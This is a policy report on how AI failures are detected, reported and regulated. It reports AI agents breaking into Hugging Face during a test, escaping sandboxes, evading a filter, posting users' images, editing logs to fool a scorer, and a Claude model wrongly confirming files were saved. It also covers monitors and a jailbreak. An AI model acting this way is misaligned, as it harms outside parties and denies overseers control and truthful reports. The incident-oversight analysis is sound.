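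The server bug began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models, rising to 16 per cent in the worst hour, according to Anthropic's own account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025). The share of people affected could be much larger than the share of requests. If the bug affected requests at random, someone who sent 100 requests at the lower rate would have a 55 per cent chance of at least one bad answer, and someone who sent ten at the higher rate would have an 83 per cent chance. If the same person's requests tended to go to the same server, fewer people would have been affected, but each of them more often.

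Early reports were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Suppose users normally give a thumbs-down to 2 per cent of answers, but to 20 per cent of those affected by a bug. When the bug affects 0.8 per cent of answers, the overall rate rises only from 2 to 2.14 per cent, and a new feature or a bad news story could easily cause a rise that large. When the bug affects 16 per cent, the rate rises to 4.9 per cent, which anyone monitoring it should notice. Even a developer that counts its sessions exactly can have an unreliable baseline for complaints, because users' willingness to complain changes from week to week.

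Complaints spiked on 29 August, when the bug started to affect many more requests. McAllister acknowledged that the company did not immediately connect the spike with a routine change to its servers. The three bugs also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not seem to have a common cause. GM's one faulty switch had led to complaints about both stalling and airbags, whereas these three bugs led to what looked like a single complaint, that Claude had got worse. An investigator who grouped all these reports together would have looked for one cause when there were three.

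Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis. *Anthropic*, a post on Willison's blog, quotes the company's explanation that its engineers have limited access to users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it meant that engineers could not simply open the bad conversations people were describing online. When a user files a formal complaint with the conversation attached, the company learns about the failure and its engineers can examine the evidence more easily.

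On 9 September, Anthropic's status page said the main bug affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, as Willison noted at the time in *Anthropic status* (2025). That description was accurate for most of August but less accurate for the hour when nearly one in six requests went wrong. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September, when it published McAllister's post-mortem (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025).

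### The same problem in 2026

Six months later, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began complaining that it had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes, this time in the product built around the model. On 4 March the company reduced the agent's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. On 26 March a bug began erasing the agent's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour, which left the agent without a record of why it was doing things. On 16 April Anthropic told the agent to keep its messages short, which made its code worse.

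The company had begun investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' own use of the product reproduced the problems. Many employees were using a different version from the public. An unrelated change to the display also hid the forgetting bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm it. The brevity instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation only when it ran a wider set during the investigation.

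Anthropic credited users who sent feedback or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. Stella Laurenzo produced one of the most thorough outside analyses, examining 6,852 Claude Code session files that contained 234,760 actions. She found that the agent had begun editing code sooner, after less research. The symptoms she reported closely matched the causes that Anthropic identified, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), although the company's account did not confirm every claim. Few drivers could give an investigator comparable evidence. Coding agents leave records on the user's side, so a user with enough sessions can measure a change instead of just describing it.

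InfoQ also quoted a user who pointed out that a person working with the agent will notice a drop in quality, while an automated process may run several more tasks before anything visibly fails. If more people leave agents to work alone, complaints could fall even if failures stay just as common.

The companies' dates show how long each fault lasted.

| Fault | Began | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
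| Flattery in GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | Rollback began 28 April | 4 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Second bug in Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 | 26 August 2025 | 5 September | 10 |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Forgotten reasoning in Claude Code | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to be brief in Claude Code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

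Even the longest of these delays is short compared with those in vehicle defect investigations, and it had little to do with diagnosis. Anthropic knew that it had reduced the default level of reasoning, and users objected soon afterwards. It first tried to make the setting easier to find, so that people who wanted more reasoning could turn it up. Most of them left it alone, and the company restored the old default after more customers complained. Fortune (2026) reported that the slow response was testing developers' loyalty to the product.

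### Incidents that testers and companies found

All of these cases involved something that users could see. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR's catalogue of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, depends much less on what users notice. Eighteen of the cases came from METR's own tests of what models can do, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR believes that most of the 24 occurred in real use. Some of them may have begun with a user's report, but METR did not collect reports directly from users.

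The catalogue does not measure how often agents misbehave or which company's agents are worst. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards (its published reports on new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post, most likely because Anthropic described more of its incidents in enough detail for METR to use. A regulator that ranked companies by such a list would give them a reason to publish less.

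METR graded each case by how far the agent had exceeded its task and what it had done to avoid detection. It found that routine monitoring could have caught all 44, which suggests that developers don't need new technology to find failures like these. The sample favours that result, though, because somebody had already caught every incident in it. METR also said that companies would have to apply the monitoring, which OpenAI had not done in July 2026.

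### Who noticed the break-in at Hugging Face

That month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody was using the agents for ordinary work, so no customer could complain about them, and Hugging Face was the first organisation to recognise the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging unauthorised messages, and cases of forbidden internet access |
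| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an internal service failed, but did not grasp what the agents had been doing |
| 11–13 July | The attack reached its height, and Hugging Face detected it at about this time |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | An OpenAI alert flagged suspicious activity in the company's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected that activity with Hugging Face |
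| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility |

Hugging Face found the intrusion in its security records. Software scanned them for anomalies, and a language model helped separate real warnings from noise, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. It stopped the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

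OpenAI still did not know that it was involved. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Three days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen login credentials that it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which was how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

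OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but that alert concerned OpenAI's own network. By then, Hugging Face had detected, stopped and announced the attack on its own systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that the leaders who dealt with the July failure had not known about the agents' message board or understood its significance, although an internal team had seen signs of it in May. The leaders repaired the damaged service and let the tests resume. NHTSA's defects office had made a similar mistake with the Cobalt. In both organisations, someone knew the important fact, but it did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

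OpenAI also had software that reads the reasoning models write while they work and looks for signs of misbehaviour. The company was running it on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI calculated that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible but may be generous. OpenAI did not say how many false alarms the same software would have raised, and it had improved its monitoring already knowing what the agents had done. Researchers had a similar advantage when they tested complaint data against the GM ignition recalls.

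Some of the agents could have reported the attack. OpenAI found several that recognised it as wrong and refused to join in. But METR found no evidence that any of them tried to warn a human, according to *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the case.

The known harm was limited. The agents got into some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and obtained credentials for several of its services, and staff there worked around the clock to contain them. Elastic, a software company, noted that the only customer content the agents reached was in five datasets of solutions to cybersecurity challenges. OpenAI reported that the agents also used four accounts on other services without permission, and that its own customers' data was not affected. Almost everyone harmed was therefore outside OpenAI. They had no access to its logs and, at first, no reason to suspect its agents.

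METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could study the agents' behaviour afterwards because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. The agents had put considerable effort into altering records of their own actions, mainly to deceive the software that scored the test. To rely on this kind of evidence, investigators will need records that an agent cannot edit.

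After the incident, OpenAI introduced a rule that staff must pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The next known test of its response was on 20 September, when an agent escaped from its restricted environment during training. The monitoring software flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but staff did not stop the training until two and a half hours later, according to news reports that Parekh collected. The published accounts do not make clear whether the 30-minute rule applied to that alert.

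### What companies found when they searched

The Hugging Face case prompted Anthropic to search its own records. PBS reported that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs for signs that a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed, and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The incidents happened between April and July, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), so the earliest had gone unrecognised for months.

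Occasional spot checks would almost certainly have missed them. If each incident took up one run, reviewers who read 1,000 of the 141,000 runs at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of finding any of the three. Anthropic found them by searching the whole set for evidence of internet access, but it began only after another company's failure had suggested what to look for. That search also won't reveal an agent that lied about its results.

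Outside testers found more cases. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, researchers used data from the research firm Transluce to show that OpenAI agents had sent more than 16,000 requests to a United Nations data site between April and June and had got around a filter meant to block them. A website's operator can count unwanted visits but may have no easy way to tell that AI agents made them, or whose agents they were.

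OpenAI also disclosed that month that its agents had taken 53 images that users had put into ChatGPT and posted them on public image-hosting sites. It said it could not notify the people affected. Unlike people in a car accident, they had no way of knowing that anything had gone wrong, and so could not complain, unless they happened to find the images online. Even then, they would probably not have suspected an agent in a training experiment.

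The tens of thousands of episodes that companies were examining in September are poorly defined. Mills (2026) first reported the story for Axios in *Scoop*. According to Parekh's summary, the episodes ranged from bypassed safeguards to attempts to evade monitors. Some occurred in tests where staff tried to make a model misbehave, and others in the real world. Many were not public. Axios's sources expected the number to grow.

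Before calculating a rate or comparing models, an investigator would want the companies to remove the provoked cases, merge repeated reports of the same event and give the number of sessions for each model.

METR has called on companies to track incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. NHTSA can demand internal documents from a carmaker once it opens an investigation. METR and Redwood, by contrast, examined the July attack at OpenAI's request, and their analysis covered only one week of it.

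### Which failures each source can detect

Whether anyone detects a failure depends on who experiences it and what records it leaves.

| Source | Failures it can reveal | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Users' complaints | Lost data, disobeyed instructions, a familiar product getting worse | Flattery, convincing false reports, harm to other people |
| Tests before release | Faults that somebody thought to test for | Faults that depend on unusual sessions or on the public version |
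| Developers' logs | Forbidden actions, including those that no person saw | Faults that nobody searches for, and poor answers that look normal |
| Third parties' records | Intrusions and unwanted traffic | Which company's agent was responsible |
| Outside evaluators | Misbehaviour that companies overlooked or did not disclose | Ordinary use to which they have no access |

Complaints are most useful when the user has something to compare the agent's behaviour with. Lemkin knew what he had told Replit's agent not to do. Claude Code's users remembered how it had worked in February, so they noticed a decline that Anthropic's evaluations had failed to measure. More logging alone would probably not have helped much, because each disappointing answer looked like an ordinary mistake, so developers still need people to report problems of this kind.

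Logs are much better for finding forbidden actions. If an agent connects to a server it has no permission to use, software can search the logs for that specific event, even if nobody was watching. The most serious known incidents have also involved forbidden actions. Users had little chance of reporting them because many happened during companies' tests and training runs.

When an agent falsely reports that it has finished a task, users may not notice, and searches for forbidden actions can miss it because the log contains only permitted actions and a false statement. Developers could automatically compare completion reports with the command log in a sample of sessions, though privacy limits on reading unreported conversations would affect how they followed up on the results.

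Third parties have the hardest time getting a report to the right place. A driver hit by a car can often read its number plate, and NHTSA's complaint form asks for a vehicle identification number. Hugging Face knows far more about AI than most victims would and had records of more than 17,000 events, but it could not tell whose agents had attacked it.

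## Who can order an AI system withdrawn, and on what grounds

Three American states have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's will take effect in January 2027. All three laws also let the public report incidents, but none lets the state order a developer to withdraw a model. In June 2026, the federal government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

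### What counts as an incident

The state laws cover "frontier models", which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
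- A "catastrophic risk" turns into actual harm.
- A loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use almost the same definition.

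Hardly any of the failures users have reported would qualify. When Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agent also misinformed Lemkin about whether he could recover his data, but the laws cover deception of the developer, not of users.

The definition also fits poorly with product defects, which usually harm a few people at a time. GM's compensation fund approved claims for 124 deaths from the ignition switch. An AI fault that killed as many people in separate accidents would not meet the 50-person threshold, and the developer would have to report the deaths only if they resulted from a "loss of control", which the laws do not define.

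The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a closer case. OpenAI's agents altered records of their own actions, and the test they were taking was meant to measure hacking skills, not to provoke deception. But the agents were mainly trying to fool the software that scored the test, and it is debatable whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge this, because it decides whether to file a report.

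California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they learn enough to reasonably believe one has happened, which makes it harder to delay reporting by avoiding a firm conclusion. The New York and Illinois rule is closer to the one for carmakers, whose deadline runs from when they should have known about a defect. However, in all three states, a developer that never searches its logs may not learn the facts that trigger the deadline.

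Every developer of a frontier model must report incidents, but the states can fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million for failing to report. A company that builds an agent on another developer's model generally has no duty to report.

### What happens to a report from the public

In California, developers and members of the public can already file reports confidentially through a portal linked from *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a web page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

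Under SB 53, a report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Most users could provide the first two, but few could explain how an event met the legal definition. Someone whose website had been attacked by an unknown agent could not say whether the agent's developer was using the agent internally. Drivers only have to tell NHTSA what their car did, and the agency's staff decide whether it might be a safety defect. SB 53 doesn't require reports to include a transcript or the model version, although the office could request them.

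California's office "shall" review reports from developers but "may" review reports from the public, so it could ignore every public report and still comply with the law. New York and Illinois make the same distinction. A duty to read public reports would not guarantee that anyone read them carefully. In 2014, NHTSA's screener had 44 seconds for each complaint.

SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, so outsiders can't check them either. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state would share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. NHTSA posts complaints online, which is how the Wisconsin trooper found other Cobalts with the same fault. A Californian who reports an AI agent can't check in this way whether others have reported the same fault.

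The legislature justified the secrecy by saying that reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This makes sense for a description of how a model got past its safeguards, which might help someone do the same, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the product's name and the date of the incident. From January 2027 the office must publish anonymised totals each year, but only for incidents it has reviewed, which may not be all those reported.

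SB 53 also requires developers to publish a way for people to contact them. Developers do not have to tell the state how many messages they receive or what the messages are about, whereas carmakers must send NHTSA their customer complaint totals.

Employees may be a better source of reports than members of the public because they can say which model was involved and where the logs are, which the public usually can't. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a serious danger.

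### Records, fines and audits

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
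| Reports from the public | Accepted, review optional | Accepted, review optional | Accepted, review optional |
| Power to demand a developer's records | None in the act | None in the act, but the state can add reporting rules | Redacted audit reports only |
| Power to order withdrawal over an incident | None | None | None |

The missing power to demand records may matter most in practice. If a user reports that an agent faked an approval message, these laws give the state no right to demand the log of that session or to search for similar ones. New York could partly close this gap, since its new office can consider requiring more information after an incident.

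Illinois relies on auditors instead. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give it all the materials it reasonably needs. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, the auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and explain any deviations.

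However, the audit covers the part of the act on safety frameworks, not the part on reporting incidents. A framework is a developer's published plan for managing catastrophic risks, and it must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical incidents. An auditor might therefore notice that the developer had not followed its plan, but has no explicit duty to search the logs for incidents the developer missed.

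The states' fines are small for the developers they cover. A first fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for even the smallest of these developers.

The frameworks offer a limited way to enforce a withdrawal. All three laws let the state fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. If a developer promised to withdraw a model after a certain kind of incident and then kept it running, the state could sue. But the developer chooses what to promise, and can change the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days.

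New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, which mainly covers the company's identity, owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Neither law lets the state cancel a statement because a model has misbehaved, as it might revoke a licence.

### The European Union's powers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is much closer to vehicle law. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

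The Commission can demand documents from these providers and evaluate their models. Under Article 93, it can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers of these systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days, and those authorities can order a system withdrawn. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to a national authority.

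### The withdrawal of June 2026

In early June 2026, a White House executive order on advanced AI set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that the order had the basic elements of a workable system but should have been mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

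On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

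David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyber weapon and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Neither side's account mentions complaints from users.

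Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. The company said the government already knew about them and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. If Anthropic was right, the order removed two models but left others that posed the same hazard, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. NHTSA had compared Tesla's Autopilot with rival systems before it pressed for a recall, and a similar comparison of AI models would have helped settle this dispute.

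Commerce did not publish the legal basis for its order. Rozenshtein thought it had probably used an "is informed" letter, which can impose an export licence requirement on a company immediately and without public comment. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The order was the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is unclear what exactly Anthropic was exporting.

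The model's weights are the easiest thing to treat as an export, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. The government could instead treat dangerous answers as controlled technology, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers. The third option is to treat remote use of the model as an export. The rules have not traditionally treated online software that way, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

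An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argued that export law fit the case poorly. It noted that, under Commerce's guidance, "potential access" to outputs that don't exist yet is not a release of technology. Commerce could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

Critics also objected to the procedure. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* pointed out that the executive order had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, and argued that Commerce had imposed it with even less process than the voluntary framework. When NHTSA ordered the recall of deadly replacement airbag inflators that April, it published its evidence and gave the public about two weeks to respond, whereas Anthropic had to comply within hours. That speed would be reasonable if the jailbreak was as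 dangerous as Sacks claimed, but even then the government should have explained its evidence soon afterwards.

Just Security, a website on law and policy, noted that some people suspected a political motive for the June order. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. That doesn't prove the June order was retaliation, but without a published standard that applied equally to other developers, the government could not convincingly dispel the suspicion.

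About two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that its safeguards were good enough for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* commented that the letter did little to explain why export controls had been used. Both models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a technology industry source said that foreign customers would now find it harder to commit to American AI because they might think Washington could switch it off.

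*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that by October the government still had not published its voluntary framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Conner described the result as a licensing system in practice, and the Center for American Progress, a think tank, called it "voluntary" in name only. OpenAI had initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. This resembles an influenced recall, except that carmakers and their customers can read the law NHTSA would enforce if a carmaker refused.

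### Suing after the harm

A state can also sue a developer after harm has occurred. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. SB 53 mainly penalises developers for failing to publish documents, report incidents or follow their own frameworks, and for making misleading statements. It does not itself require particular safeguards.

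A lawsuit could produce evidence the state cannot demand under SB 53, because courts can make a company hand over its records. The plaintiffs' expert in the Bookout case studied Toyota's source code, but the trial took place six years after the crash. California sued about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and a court may need years to decide the case. By then OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved several times.

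Lawsuits also depend on somebody knowing whom to sue. Hugging Face did not know at first, and many smaller victims might never find out.

### Whether an agency should have a recall power

Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the order, Rozenshtein argued that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress should first set standards and a procedure.

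Amodei's proposal relies on expert assessments, so it would not require anyone to read complaints. An AI defects office modelled on NHTSA's would collect reports from users, developers and third parties, demand the logs it needed to check them, and seek a withdrawal if it found a defect. It would not have to approve models before release. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in when evidence of a problem appears. Some objections to an "FDA for AI", which would approve models before release as the FDA approves new drugs, would therefore not apply.

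The June order is a good argument for such an office. The government was able to withdraw two models without a recall law, but it applied no public standard and held no hearing. A law like the Safety Act would make officials publish their evidence, consider the developer's response and prove their case in court if the developer still refused to act. It would protect developers from arbitrary orders as well as users from dangerous products. It could also cover problems unrelated to exports, such as an agent that keeps deleting its users' files.

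But a recall law would give a hostile administration a more respectable way to punish a company. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* warned that the June order had greatly increased central control over advanced computing and that the administration was treating AI like a weapon. Hearings and courts would limit abuse, but to act against an urgent threat, an office would need some power to suspend a model before a hearing.

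A mistaken withdrawal could also do harm. Most owners can keep driving a recalled car while they wait for the repair, but when a developer switches off a model, all its customers lose it at once. Some would move to an older model that might make more mistakes than the withdrawn one.

An agency might also be too slow to help with many faults. The companies fixed each of the ChatGPT and Claude faults within 34 days without being ordered to, whereas NHTSA's preliminary evaluations usually take much longer than its 120-day target. The power to order a withdrawal would therefore matter mainly when a developer disputed a defect or did not know about it.

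A withdrawal order would be even less useful for models whose weights are public. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. An agency could stop a company from distributing more copies, but users would still have theirs, much as the replacement inflators stayed in cars after NHTSA's order.

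The case for letting an agency demand records is stronger. If officials wrongly suspect a fault, the developer loses some staff time and may have to disclose sensitive information, but its customers keep the product. And without the developer's logs, the agency would struggle to tell whether a model was defective enough to withdraw.

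## Applying the vehicle risk matrix to an AI agent

An agency that could demand a developer's logs would still have to decide which complaints justified the demand. NHTSA's risk matrix helps with such decisions, and a hypothetical case can show how well it works for an AI agent.

Suppose a coding agent runs 2 million sessions a day. In one week, its developer receives 40 credible complaints that the agent deleted files against the user's instructions. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

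### From 40 complaints to a rate

The agent ran 14 million sessions that week, so there was one complaint for every 350,000 sessions. But many people who lose files don't complain. Some restore a backup, and others assume they made the mistake themselves. To estimate the true number of incidents, the developer would need to know what share of them users report, which it probably doesn't.

NHTSA's generic matrix has no numbers for its frequency levels, so this example defines them by incidents per million sessions. Level 1 is less than 1, level 2 is 1 to 10, level 3 is 10 to 100, level 4 is 100 to 1,000, and level 5 is more than 1,000.

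| Share of incidents reported (illustrative) | Incidents in the week | Rate per session | Frequency level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 1 in 350,000 | 2 |
| One in 10 | 400 | 1 in 35,000 | 3 |
| One in 100 | 4,000 | 1 in 3,500 | 4 |
| One in 1,000 | 40,000 | 1 in 350 | 5 |

The same 40 complaints could therefore put the fault at any level from 2 to 5. The developer could narrow the range by checking a random sample of sessions. Software would pick out those in which the agent deleted something, and reviewers would compare each deletion with the user's instructions. In 100,000 sessions, they could expect to find about 286 wrongful deletions if users report one in 1,000, about 29 if users report one in 100, and only three if users report one in 10. Even a fairly small review would usually be enough to identify the right level.

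As with ARC's inflators, the denominator matters. If one session in 20 involves deleting anything, dividing by only those sessions makes the rate 20 times higher, which in this example would move the fault up one level unless it was already at the top. Either denominator is defensible, but the developer should choose one and set the frequency levels to match before seeing the complaints.

Comparing two periods can avoid the problem of under-reporting. Suppose there were 10 complaints about lost files in the week before an update and 40 in the week after, with the same number of sessions. Incidents then roughly quadrupled, whether users report one in 10 or one in 1,000, provided that the share they report stayed the same. A widely shared post about lost files in the second week would undermine that assumption.

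Complaints would still be needed alongside log searches. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents.

### How concealment changes the result

NHTSA measures severity by injuries, so the severity scale has to be adapted for AI agents too. A severe loss might be permanent, such as the loss of the only copy of a company's records. A moderate loss might take days of work to repair, and a minor one a few minutes. Suppose the losses in this case are moderate.

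If the agent tells the user what it has deleted, the user can stop it and restore the files. A moderate harm with such good detectability belongs at severity level 2. If the agent deletes the same files but reports that everything went to plan, the user may not discover the loss for weeks, and by then newer backups may have replaced the one that held the files. The harm then belongs at severity level 4.

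| Share of incidents reported (illustrative) | Frequency level | Agent announces the deletion | Agent conceals the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | Green | Yellow |
| One in 10 | 3 | Green | Red |
| One in 100 | 4 | Yellow | Red |
| One in 1,000 | 5 | Red | Red |

Investigators would not have to decide whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. In one incident that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 4.6 told a user that it had saved files to disk, when the files existed only in its temporary working context. The user asked twice, and both times the model confirmed that the files were saved. The data disappeared when the software condensed that context. This could have been scheming or an error, but either way the user had no warning that the data would be lost.

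Concealment also makes complaints less likely. Suppose 30 of the 40 complaints concern deletions that the agent announced, and users report one in 10 of those. The other 10 concern concealed deletions, and users report only one in 1,000 of those. There would be 300 announced deletions and 10,000 concealed ones, so concealed deletions would account for a quarter of the complaints but 97 per cent of the incidents. An investigator should therefore score the two groups separately, because an average reporting rate would hide the more dangerous group.

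The colours in the matrix are less reliable than the reasoning behind them, because NHTSA bases its matrices on long experience with particular vehicle hazards and nobody has comparable experience with lost files. A developer or agency would have to test its chosen levels on past incidents before relying on them.

### A ratio that needs no session count

An outside group such as the Loss of Control Observatory usually can't count sessions. Drug regulators have a similar problem, because the reports of suspected side effects they receive from doctors and patients don't show how many people took the drug. One solution is to compare what people report about one drug with what they report about all the others.

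For an AI model, let *a* be the number of reports about the model that mention deleted files, and *b* the number of other reports about it. Let *c* and *d* be the same two counts for all other models. The proportional reporting ratio is:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

Suppose 30 of 200 reports about one model mention deletion, compared with 60 of 1,800 reports about all other models. The shares are 15 per cent and 3.33 per cent, a ratio of 4.5. If the model had the same share as the others, only about seven of its 200 reports would mention deletion.

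*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes a common rule that flags a combination of drug and side effect if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and a chi-squared test gives at least 4. The test measures how far the counts differ from what we would expect if the drug made no difference. In this example it gives about 54, so the model easily qualifies to be flagged.

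Another approach uses the lower end of the ratio's 95 per cent confidence interval, which here runs from about 3.0 to 6.8. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) warns that requiring this lower end to be well above 1 could miss side effects that raise risk only modestly. It recommends reducing false alarms by requiring more reports instead of a higher ratio.

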